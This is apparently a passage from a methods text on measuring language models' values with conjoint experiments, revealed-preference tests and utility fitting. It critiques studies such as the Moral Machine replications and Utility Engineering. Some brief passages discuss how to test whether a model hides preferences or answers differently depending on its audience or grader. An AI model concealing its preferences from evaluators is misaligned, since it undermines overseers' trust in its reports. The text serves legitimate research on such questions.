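The first of the method's three assumptions is that the attributes are random, which the researcher's software guarantees for people and models alike. The second is that earlier tasks don't affect later choices. With people, researchers check this by comparing results across tasks. For example, the penalty for needing an interpreter ranged from 13 to 19 points across the five immigration tasks, a spread that chance could explain. With a model, researchers can guarantee this by starting a new conversation for each task.

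The third assumption is that a profile's position doesn't affect the choice, and researchers need to test this with models. If a model picks the first profile regardless of content in a share s of the tasks, every AMCE is multiplied by 1 − s, even when profiles are placed at random. The order of attributes within a profile can also matter, so researchers should vary it.

### Comparing the choices with real votes

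Choices between invented people have no consequences, so they may not resemble real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, so researchers know which attributes they saw. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed invented applicants described by the same attributes to 1,979 citizens of these municipalities, and compared 21 attribute effects with those in the real votes.

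| Design | Average difference from the votes, in points | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 |
| Two applicants in short texts, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university students and staff) | 7 | 28 |

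The short text about one applicant looked most like the real leaflet, but it did worse than the paired table. People probably paid more attention to pairs: 72% of those who read single texts accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw paired tables. Even the best design predicted the overall rejection rate poorly, giving 21% when the rate in the votes was 37%. Conjoints are therefore better evidence of which attributes matter than of how much support a profile would get.

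Conjoints may also reduce socially desirable responding, because a respondent who rejects a foreigner can point to some other attribute as the reason. The Swiss results give this some support. The constitution forbids discrimination by origin, but voters were 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar Dutch ones, and the paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. However, respondents had the same excuses with the single-applicant table, which greatly understated the penalty, so the paired table may have worked more by making respondents pay attention than by giving them cover. The study also had no direct question about origin for comparison. As with list experiments, the excuse can help with a model only if the model has a preference it would otherwise hide.

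### A 2:1 ratio without a trade-off

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two draft replies. Each draft is accurate or inaccurate, and kind or blunt, with equal probability. The assistant always picks the more accurate draft and considers kindness only if the two are equally accurate. If they are also equally kind, it picks at random.

An accurate draft faces an inaccurate rival half the time and always beats it. The other half of the time its rival is also accurate, and it wins half of those contests. An accurate draft therefore wins 75% of the time and an inaccurate one wins 25%, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of accuracy is 0.50.

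Accuracy decides half of a kind draft's comparisons, and the kind draft wins half of those. When accuracy doesn't decide, the kind draft beats every blunt draft and half of the other kind ones, so it wins 75% of the time. Overall, a kind draft wins 62.5% of its comparisons and a blunt draft wins 37.5%, so the AMCE of kindness is the difference, 0.25.

This assistant never gives up any accuracy for kindness, even though its AMCEs make accuracy look worth twice as much as kindness. Both AMCEs are correct as effects on its choices, but their ratio is not a rate of exchange. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto say that their method makes no assumption about how respondents decide, and they mention this kind of rule, called lexicographic, as one possibility.

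The ratio also depends on which drafts the researcher includes. If 90% of them are accurate, two drafts tie on accuracy 82% of the time, so the assistant chooses by kindness more often. The AMCE of kindness rises to 0.41 and that of accuracy stays at 0.50, even though the assistant follows the same rule. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recommend making all combinations equally likely unless there is a strong reason not to, and always reporting the distribution.

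In this example, an AMCE of 0.50 is a clue that the assistant follows a strict rule. It is the highest possible value for an evenly randomized attribute with two levels, because both profiles have the same level half of the time. But a little randomness in the choices hides the clue. In the next table, the first assistant follows the strict rule in four tasks out of five and picks at random in the fifth, while the second weighs accuracy against kindness. Each assistant has the same two AMCEs, 0.40 and 0.20.

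| Type of task | Strict rule with random choices | Weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy differs: picks the accurate draft | 90% | 93% |
| Only kindness differs: picks the kind draft | 90% | 79% |
| One draft is better on both: picks it | 90% | 98% |
| One is accurate, the other kind: picks the accurate draft | 90% | 77% |

Researchers should therefore report the choices for each type of task as well as the AMCEs, especially the choices where two values conflict. A model that chooses accuracy in every conflict might still be weighing it against kindness, if the inaccuracies were serious and the gains in kindness small. To test this, researchers need to include several levels of each attribute, with errors ranging from harmless rounding to dangerous mistakes and tone ranging from slight coolness to cruelty. If even the largest gain in kindness never outweighs the smallest error, the model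 puts accuracy first within that range and does not trade it for kindness.

### Averages over people and over scenarios

Abramson and colleagues argued in 2022 that an AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose 40% of voters always choose the military veteran, and 60% prefer the candidate who did not serve, but only use military service to break ties. With the figures from the last example, the AMCE of military service is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.05. It is positive even though most voters prefer candidates who did not serve.

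*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE for research on elections. The average is useful in itself to a candidate, who wants to know how many votes an attribute gains or loses. It is less useful for learning what most voters prefer.

Even when the respondent is a single model, an AMCE averaged over scenarios can mislead in the same way as one averaged over people. A model that strongly favors honesty in medical conversations and slightly favors tact in social ones will have a positive AMCE for honesty overall, which hides its preference for tact. The same problem arises when a researcher pools several personas or models. Researchers can avoid it by calculating the AMCE for each kind of scenario and each respondent before averaging.

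The margin of error also has to be interpreted differently for a model. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) treat each person as one independent unit, however many choices that person makes. In a study of one model, the independent units are the tasks, so the margin of error covers other tasks of the same kind but not other models or system prompts. Molitor and colleagues also warn that checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they look significant produces too many false findings. It is tempting to do this with a model because running another thousand tasks costs little. Their confidence intervals remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

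### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint on moral choices is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. People decided, for example, whether the car should kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. The experiment collected 40 million decisions.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave such dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4, and excluded every reply that did not clearly choose a side. The smaller version of Llama 2 clearly chose a side in about 80% of its dilemmas. A larger version almost never did, so Takemoto dropped it. Results like these cover only the dilemmas in which a model clearly chose a side, and those may not be typical.

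Most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but Takemoto found them more "uncompromising" than people. A study of 52 models, Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put numbers on this. The AMCE for saving humans over pets was above 0.9 for GPT-4 and about 0.6 for people. (These dilemmas set humans directly against pets, so the maximum is 1 and not 0.50.)

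Part of this gap comes from comparing one respondent with many. If 80% of people save the humans and 20% save the pets, the human AMCE is 0.6. A model that always saves the humans has an AMCE of 1. The human figure is lower only because people disagree, so the model may hold the majority's view no more strongly than most people do.

Some preferences changed after a model update. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an AMCE of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Overall agreement with people can also hide differences in how models weigh particular factors. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Newer models agreed with people more often, but the AMCEs showed that they weighed the factors in the stories quite differently from people.

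The largest study so far is Takemoto (2026), *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Each judged 10,000 scenarios, or 5,000 if it reasoned before answering. The scenarios varied nine factors, among them age, social status, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto then measured how far each model's nine AMCEs (m) were from the human ones (h):

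D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

The distance between models and people fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, and size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Takemoto concludes that moral judgment improves predictably with scale.

The distance is a doubtful measure of moral judgment. If the human AMCE for some factor is 0.3, a model that ignores the factor is 0.3 away, so it counts as more human than a model that always sides with the human majority, which is 0.7 away. Small models may also misread long scenarios, which pulls their AMCEs towards zero and away from people's strongest preferences, so some of the improvement may come from better reading. And two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions. The nine AMCEs give much more information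 about a model's choices than the single distance does.

When models are meant to replace human participants, agreement with people is the right standard. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) had five models imitate the participants of six published conjoint studies. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right but did poorly on its size.

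### Pricing an effect and showing that one is negligible

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) used a conjoint experiment to study advice that people actually ask for. Twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.8, recommended one of five invented hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget or an environmentally minded couple. The hotels varied at random in seven attributes and in their position on the list. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment. The table shows averages over all the models.

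| Change | Effect on the chance of a recommendation, in points | Equivalent in dollars per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 126 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 33 |
| First on the list instead of a later place | +2.9 | 12 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chain instead of independent hotel | −1.8 | −7 |

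The effect of management replies was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to +0.7). A small study might find the same average with an interval from −8 to +8, which would also be nonsignificant but would leave room for a large effect. Showing that an effect is negligible therefore takes an equivalence test. Before collecting data, Baig and colleagues decided that any effect under 1.5 points in either direction was too small to matter. They then ran two one-sided tests, which rejected effects of +1.5 or more and of −1.5 or less, so they could conclude that any effect of the replies was negligible.

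An auditor can use the same test to support a claim such as "the patient's nationality makes no difference". The auditor has to set the limit according to the decision being studied, because a difference of 1.5 points may be trivial in choosing a hotel but unacceptable in allocating a hospital bed.

To convert effects into dollars, Baig and colleagues first checked that the chance of a recommendation fell with each rise in price. It fell by 21.4 points from $129 to $189 and by another 8.7 points from $189 to $249. The total drop is about 30 points over $120, or 0.25 points per dollar. Eco-certification adds 11.6 points, so it is worth 11.6/0.25, or about $46.

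This conversion treats every dollar alike, although the first $60 reduced the chance far more than the second $60 did. Eco-certification is worth about $33 at the rate for the first $60 and about $80 at the rate for the second. The $126 for a top rating is more than the range of prices in the experiment. A model that followed a strict rule, choosing by rating and using price only to break ties, would also pass the price check. The conversion would then assign a dollar value to its rating, even though no discount could make up for a worse rating.

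The averages don't show how much the models differed. The effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points. A hotel's place on the list had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

The weights changed little with the wording of the request, the temperature or the layout, but depended on the traveller. The models treated eco-certification as worth $65 for the environmentally minded couple and $37 for the family. A good adviser should adapt in this way, so the weights describe how the models serve a particular customer and are only weak evidence of whether the models themselves value the environment.

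### Choices with and without a stated cost

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which of two qualities a future update to them should improve. It compared 32 qualities, such as honesty and pride, in all 496 pairs and in both orders. This design is simpler than a conjoint because each option is a single quality.

In one version, improving a quality left the other unchanged, and in the other version it reduced the quality the model did not choose. Yazan also varied who would receive the update and who should choose, which made eight versions and 31,744 answers in total. When improving one quality did not reduce the other and the model was choosing for itself, honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average and pride won 10%.

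Stating that improvement involved a loss changed little at the top of the rankings, and no moral quality fell significantly in any model. The clearest change was in Qwen3.8-27B, where honesty won 50% of its comparisons when improvement involved no loss and 77% when it did. The same preferences can produce both figures, because choices in the no-loss version depend only on the value of an improvement, while choices in the other version also depend on what the model would lose. A respondent that regards itself as honest enough may see little point in becoming more honest and still refuse to become less so. A researcher who wants to know which qualities a model would protect therefore needs the version with a loss.

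Yazan compared 384 win rates between versions and found 26 significant changes, 16 of them when the update was for another assistant. Yazan concludes that the order of the qualities is largely stable. But each win rate rests on only 31 comparisons, so even a large change may not be statistically significant. The significant changes that Yazan reports were all above 11 points. An equivalence test would have shown how many of the other 358 differences were negligible.

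The order of the qualities is another reason for doubt. When the qualities swapped places, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the pairs with a clear answer. Yazan counted these conflicts as ties, which can hide real changes. The downside was also only described in the prompt, and no update followed, so the answers remain stated preferences.

### When an effect counts as a value

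*PolMeth Europe*, the slides of a 2026 talk on survey experiments, distinguishes two uses of conjoints that researchers often confuse. One is to find out how a piece of information affects stated choices, and the other is to measure preferences.

Few conditions must hold for the first use to work on language models. Randomly assigning attributes identifies their effect on a model's choices, whether the model retrieves an attitude, constructs a preference on the spot or reacts to a word that was common in its training data. A company that wants to know which job applicants its assistant will favour needs only this effect, provided that the test resembles the real task.

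The second use requires more than one set of scenarios, because a value should show across different situations. If a model favours honest drafts in medical advice, job references and condolence letters, with different competing attributes each time, it makes sense to say that the model values honesty. If the effect appears only in medical advice, the model may be following a rule about medicine.

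The size of the AMCE is a poor guide in such comparisons. Suppose we add a third attribute, whether a draft is legal, and the assistant with the strict rule puts legality first. The AMCE of accuracy then falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and that of kindness from 0.25 to 0.125, although the assistant still ranks accuracy above kindness. A better test is to use the choices in one set of scenarios to predict which value the assistant will favor when values conflict in another set, and then check the prediction.

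## Comparing what a model says with what it chooses

A model can rank honesty first in a questionnaire and still pick the less honest of two actions in a story. When people's statements and choices conflict like this, economists have usually trusted the choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy instead of from assumptions about their satisfaction, which nobody could measure. As Da Silva and Bonini summarize the idea in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, a consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when another was also affordable reveals a preference for the first.

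### What choices must satisfy

A utility function gives each option a number so that the respondent always chooses the option with the highest number. Some sets of choices don't fit any utility function. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness, kindness over privacy, and privacy over honesty. The first two choices require a higher number for honesty than for privacy, and the third requires the opposite, although the model never contradicts itself on any single pair.

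If a researcher offers all three options at once and the model picks honesty, it has passed over privacy, which it chose when those were the only two options. This breaks axiom α, as stated in lecture notes from Columbia University: a respondent who chooses an option from a larger set must also choose it from any subset that contains it. Axiom β covers ties: if a respondent would accept either of two options from a small set, enlarging the set can't leave only one of them acceptable. Choices that satisfy both axioms can be represented by a utility function.

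Real answers contain noise, so we should expect a few cycles. A respondent that tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that choices alone do not reveal a motive. Someone who takes the smaller of two slices of cake may have a small appetite or may be leaving the larger slice for a friend. Politeness can also lead people to violate axiom α, which says that a chosen option should still be chosen when some of the other options are removed. A guest whose rule is never to take the largest slice will take the medium one from a plate of three, but the small one if only the small and medium slices are left. Both choices follow from the rule, so anyone who knows it can predict them.

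Economists have also differed over what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the 1930s still treated preferences as mental evaluations that lead people to act, not as rationalisations of behaviour after the fact. A researcher can instead use the word to summarise a language model's choices without taking any view on what goes on inside the model, but a preference in this sense can't explain those choices.

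### How far people overstate what they would pay

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average.

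The average hides how much hypothetical bias varies. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, the median was 1.35, and the highest was 25. A few high ratios can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, nine comparisons at 1.35 and one at 13.85 would also average 2.60. A later, larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated that hypothetical values were overstated by a factor of two.

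Murphy and colleagues also objected to some of the data behind the factor of 3. List and Gallet had only eight comparisons in which people named a price for giving something up. Two of these, both from one study, had ratios at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study measured real values with an auction and hypothetical values with an open-ended question, so its ratios mixed the effect of real money with the effect of a different method. Murphy and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons that used the same method for both values.

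In the simplest statistical model, the bias grew with the amount. A hypothetical value of $10 was close to what people would actually pay, while one of $32.50 was about twice what they would pay. Questions that asked people to choose among options showed less bias than other formats, but many of the other results changed with the details of the statistical model.

### Three meanings of "revealed"

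In the human studies, researchers ask the same question with and without real money involved. Most comparisons of what models say with what they choose change something other than the money. Researchers also use the word "revealed" for at least three kinds of evidence.

If a model says honesty matters more than loyalty, a researcher can check whether its choices match in three ways. The first is to describe an employee who discovers a colleague's false expense claims and ask the model to choose between reporting them and keeping quiet. The situation is detailed, but the answer has no consequences. The second is to give the model an email tool and see whether it sends the report. The third is to study what the model told real users who asked for advice about dishonest colleagues.

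Economists would usually still call the answer about the invented employee a stated preference, because it has no consequences. It may be more informative than the answer to an abstract question, though, since the model has to apply its values to a case. Fewer studies require models to carry out their choices. One is *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), in which 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose.

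Some studies use material closer to ordinary use but do not observe that use directly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned requests for advice on Reddit into 3,000 scenarios and compared ten models' decisions with their answers to a standard value questionnaire. The correlation was only 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for 55 human participants, so the link between stated values and the values shown in decisions is weak in people too.

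Some of the weakness in such correlations can come from noise. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the statements × reliability of the choices)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, even a perfect relation between them would appear as a correlation of 0.49, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.6. Anyone who reports a gap between what a model says and what it chooses should therefore also report how consistent each measure is across different wordings.

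Another approach is to have the model write out what it would say in a situation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models often wrote dialogue that did not match the values they had stated, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced this mismatch more than intervening in the reasoning did.

### From a principle to a case

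Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared answers to general questions with choices in invented scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, put each to models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in ten paraphrases, and then presented several scenarios in which the same principle seemed to apply. Their simplest measure is

deviation = |share of choices that follow the principle in the scenarios − share of answers that endorse it in general|

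The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. On one question about risk it reached 1.00 for GPT-4.1, a complete reversal. Gu and colleagues argue that a model infers from the context which principle should apply, so small changes in a scenario can lead it to apply a different one.

However, some of the pairs do not test the same preference. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. A model could answer this question about human behaviour correctly without sharing the priority. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. The two answers can differ without being inconsistent, because Peter need not be typical.

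In another pair, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, and the scenario has the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. A model with no stereotype might pick each pronoun half the time, but it would get a deviation of 0.5 if "she" counts as a departure from the principle. The general questions also take "yes" or "no" as answers, while the scenarios take A or B, so a bias towards the word "no" would add to the measured gap.

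*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) matched statements and choices more closely. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values, such as equality and social power, to make 7,392 cases. In each case, a model first stated how far it agreed with the value, then chose between two written actions, one meant to express the value and one meant to reject it. The choice conflicted with the statement in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

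Shen and colleagues' headline score makes the gap look much larger. They used the F1 score, which here is

F1 = 2 × (cases where both reject the value) / (2 × cases where both reject it + cases of mismatch)

The F1 score leaves out cases in which the model both endorses a value and acts on it, although most of the answers were endorsements. GPT-3.5 Turbo's statements matched its actions in 81% of cases and GPT-4o mini's in 85%, yet their F1 scores were 0.18 and 0.56. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and note that random answers would score about 0.3. The share of mismatches is easier to interpret.

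A mismatch also depends on whether the action expresses the value that the researchers assign to it. In one case, a model rejected social power at work but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count that as endorsing social power, but many managers would consider it part of their job. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions and judged 88% of them correct. The remaining 12% is substantial compared with a mismatch of 14% to 19%.

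### When the model may decline to choose

The answer options can change the result even more than the scenarios do. Mahajan and colleagues tested how letting models answer that two values are equal, or that the priority depends on the situation, affects the agreement between their statements and choices. They used 24 models and 16 values from Anthropic's and OpenAI's principles, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity.

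To measure stated values, Mahajan and colleagues asked each model to compare every pair of values in the abstract, in both orders and five wordings, and ranked the values by the share of comparisons they won. To measure the values behind its choices, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Another model had labelled the values behind each action. When the tested model chose an action, the values behind it counted as winning and those behind the rejected action as losing. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and then into ranks from 1 to 16. The rank correlation between the two lists is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

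| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the ranking. They think this removes weak comparisons, where a forced answer is poor evidence of the model's priorities, and that the remaining comparisons predict its choices better. The answer options also affected how agreement varied with capability. Among 16 models with a capability score, more capable models had clearly higher agreement in the middle set-up (a correlation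 of 0.58), but not when every question forced a choice (−0.2).

Leaving out neutral answers also changes what the ranking measures. Each value takes part in 150 abstract comparisons. If truthfulness wins 100 and loses 50, its win rate is 67%. If creativity gets a neutral answer in 140 and wins 8 of the other 10, its win rate is 80% and it ranks above truthfulness. Those few wins may also have come against unimportant values, and a simple win rate doesn't adjust for that. The 0.7 therefore describes agreement on the comparisons where the model chose one value over the other, and may not hold for the rest.

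Excluding neutral answers from the dilemmas can also leave too few decisions to rank the values reliably. A model that answers neutrally in 98% of the dilemmas leaves only 60 decisions for ranking 16 values. Chance then determines much of the order, and the correlation falls towards zero. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so chance can also explain modest negative correlations.

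A low correlation in this set-up can hide perfect consistency. A model that answers "it depends" to both the abstract question and the dilemma has given the same answer twice, but the calculation excludes both. Researchers should therefore report the share of neutral answers to the abstract questions and to the dilemmas, and how often a model that was neutral in the abstract was also neutral in the dilemmas. The forced version is still useful for estimating what a model would do if it had to act, which matters for an agent that can't hand the decision back to anyone.

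Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its own ranking of the 16 values by putting that ranking in the system prompt. This rarely helped, and the Claude models' choices agreed with their rankings less than before. The prompt may have misrepresented the models' answers, because it told them always to follow the higher-ranked value, whereas they had often answered that the priority depends on the situation.

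### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

Researchers can also test whether a model's many choices are consistent with one another, rather than with what it says. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, taken from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer A or B, and each pair appeared in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues call these stated preferences because nothing happened as a result of the answers.

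They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers x 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the researchers then check how well these predict comparisons they had left out.

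The predictions improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triads formed a cycle, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

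These results show that a single ordering summarises much of large models' answers to such questions, and that their choices are far from random. They don't show what the ordering is based on. A respondent that always chose the outcome with the shorter description would never produce a cycle, and a utility that fell with each extra letter would predict all its choices. The lotteries and the open questions are better evidence, because such a respondent would probably fail both. But they still test only what the model writes about imagined outcomes.

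A fitted utility also assigns a number to every outcome, including any the model would have declined to rank if allowed.

The paper's most striking finding also depends on the fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. They described the utility of N lives in a country by

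U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a and their constants b differ by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a). With d = 1.15 and a = 0.5, the rate is about 10 to 1. With a = 0.25, which means the model's choices depend less on the number of lives, the same d gives about 100 to 1. A small difference between countries can therefore produce an extreme rate if that dependence is weak. A researcher could check such a rate by offering the model the trade directly, with ten lives on one side and one on the other.

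### Testing the axioms one by one

The economic theory has to be adapted somewhat before it can be applied to a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes one agent who chooses under explicit budgets, while tests on models treat the prompt as something like a budget. The theory is easier to adapt to investment choices, because the researcher can state the exact return and risk of every option.

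Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between portfolios, answering with a single token and no reasoning. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model preferred it. The models also ranked portfolios consistently, with transitivity scores from 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1 for several others.

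The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical, because position bias led nine of the 12 to choose the same label nearly every time. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias harmless in this case, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. It would matter in a value dilemma, where two options can be equally attractive but lead to very different outcomes.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this as

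index = 2 / (1 + exp(|change in log-odds|))

so 1 means no change. The scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which correspond to odds that shift by a factor of about 1.2 and about 15. This requirement is stricter than axiom α, which concerns only which option the respondent chooses. If the odds fall from a million to one to 65,000 to one, the choice stays the same but the index is very low. Buchanan and Foster accordingly conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their strength is not, and that the instability becomes visible mainly when a model is almost indifferent.

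They also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using

utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ its standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and another that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With the β of 0.003 estimated for Qwen 3 8B, their utilities are 7.0 and 4.6, so the riskier one wins. With the 0.011 estimated for Ministral 3 8B, they are −1.0 and 3.6, and the safer one wins. All 12 models were averse to risk, but an investor would get different advice from different models.

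Finally, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of β, and its choices matched them closely. Developers can therefore train a model to have a coherent preference of their choosing. Coherence does not show whether a preference was trained deliberately, arose as a by-product of other training, or came from imitating cautious investors in the training data.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

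A poor choice need not reflect a bad preference. A player who contributes little to a common fund may be selfish, or may have overlooked the benefits in later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated preferences and errors together. They described an outcome by the model's own earnings X, its partner's earnings Y and an environmental effect E, with a utility proportional to

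m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + vE

Here a is the weight on the partner's earnings relative to the model's own, e is the aversion to inequality, and m and v are the weights on money and the environment. A second set of parameters allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, occasional random choices, and choices that only loosely follow the utility.

Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives the partner 0.8, so contributing it leaves the player 0.6 tokens worse off. A player who cares only about earnings, with weight a on the partner's and 1 − a on their own, benefits from contributing when 0.8a is greater than 0.6(1 − a), or when a is above 0.43. A player with a = 0.5 should therefore contribute everything, and a player with a = 0 should contribute nothing. But at a = 0.5 the advantage of contributing is small, so an error-prone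 player will sometimes hold tokens back, and researchers who ignored errors would mistake this for selfishness.

Abels and colleagues gave three recent open models three games about shared resources and 15 choice tasks, mostly about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Ten of the tasks came from earlier research, and five were new. In the tasks, all three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own. In every game, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and concern for the environment was lower than in the tasks. Predictions based on the task estimates were too low for the models' own earnings in the last round of each game. But estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others.

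Given that last result, the gap is unlikely to be pure noise. The models seem to behave in one fairly regular way in games and in another when asked to divide money. One possible reason is that the prompt told the models their partner in the games followed a fixed script. A model may try to get the highest score in such a game but treat dividing money as a question about fairness. Playing to win against a script is weak evidence of how a model would treat a person.

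### Insincerity, context or method

If a gap comes from the method, it should shrink when the researcher gives both questions the same answer format, the same neutral options and balanced orders. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, changing the options for the abstract questions was enough to move one model's correlation from 0.2 to 0.7. Researchers should match the two measurements, as Murphy and colleagues did with the human studies, before looking for a deeper explanation.

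If a model's values depend on context, the gap between what it says and what it chooses should remain after this matching and follow identifiable details of the situation. For example, a model may say that honesty generally comes before kindness, but choose the kind reply whenever the truth is trivial and the listener is grieving. Its general statement is then incomplete but not false. Researchers can find such exceptions with a conjoint design that varies the stakes and the listener independently, and can confirm them with new scenarios. The regular difference that Abels and colleagues found between tasks and games fits this explanation best.

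A researcher can measure a gap between what a model says and what it chooses if both tendencies are repeatable, but calling the model insincere also requires evidence that it held a settled attitude before the question and gave an answer that conflicted with it. If the model withholds a preference when asked directly, its statements should move towards its choices when it has less reason to make a good impression. Researchers could test this by changing what the model believes about its audience, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader. Gu, Shen, Mahajan and their colleagues did not, so the gaps they found are not evidence that the models were hiding anything.

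## Attaching real consequences to a model's choices

In most of these comparisons, the model's choice had no real consequences. When a model chose to report a colleague for false expense claims, for example, the colleague was invented. Economists have the same problem with surveys, in which people overstate what they would pay. One remedy is to carry out whatever the respondent chooses. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if a respondent who cares about the outcome does best by answering truthfully.

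### How a random price rewards the truth

The standard example is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, proposed in 1964. To find out what a mug is worth to someone, the researcher asks for the highest price the person would pay and then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the person buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. The answer affects only whether the person buys the mug, not the price, so naming a low figure doesn't get them a discount.

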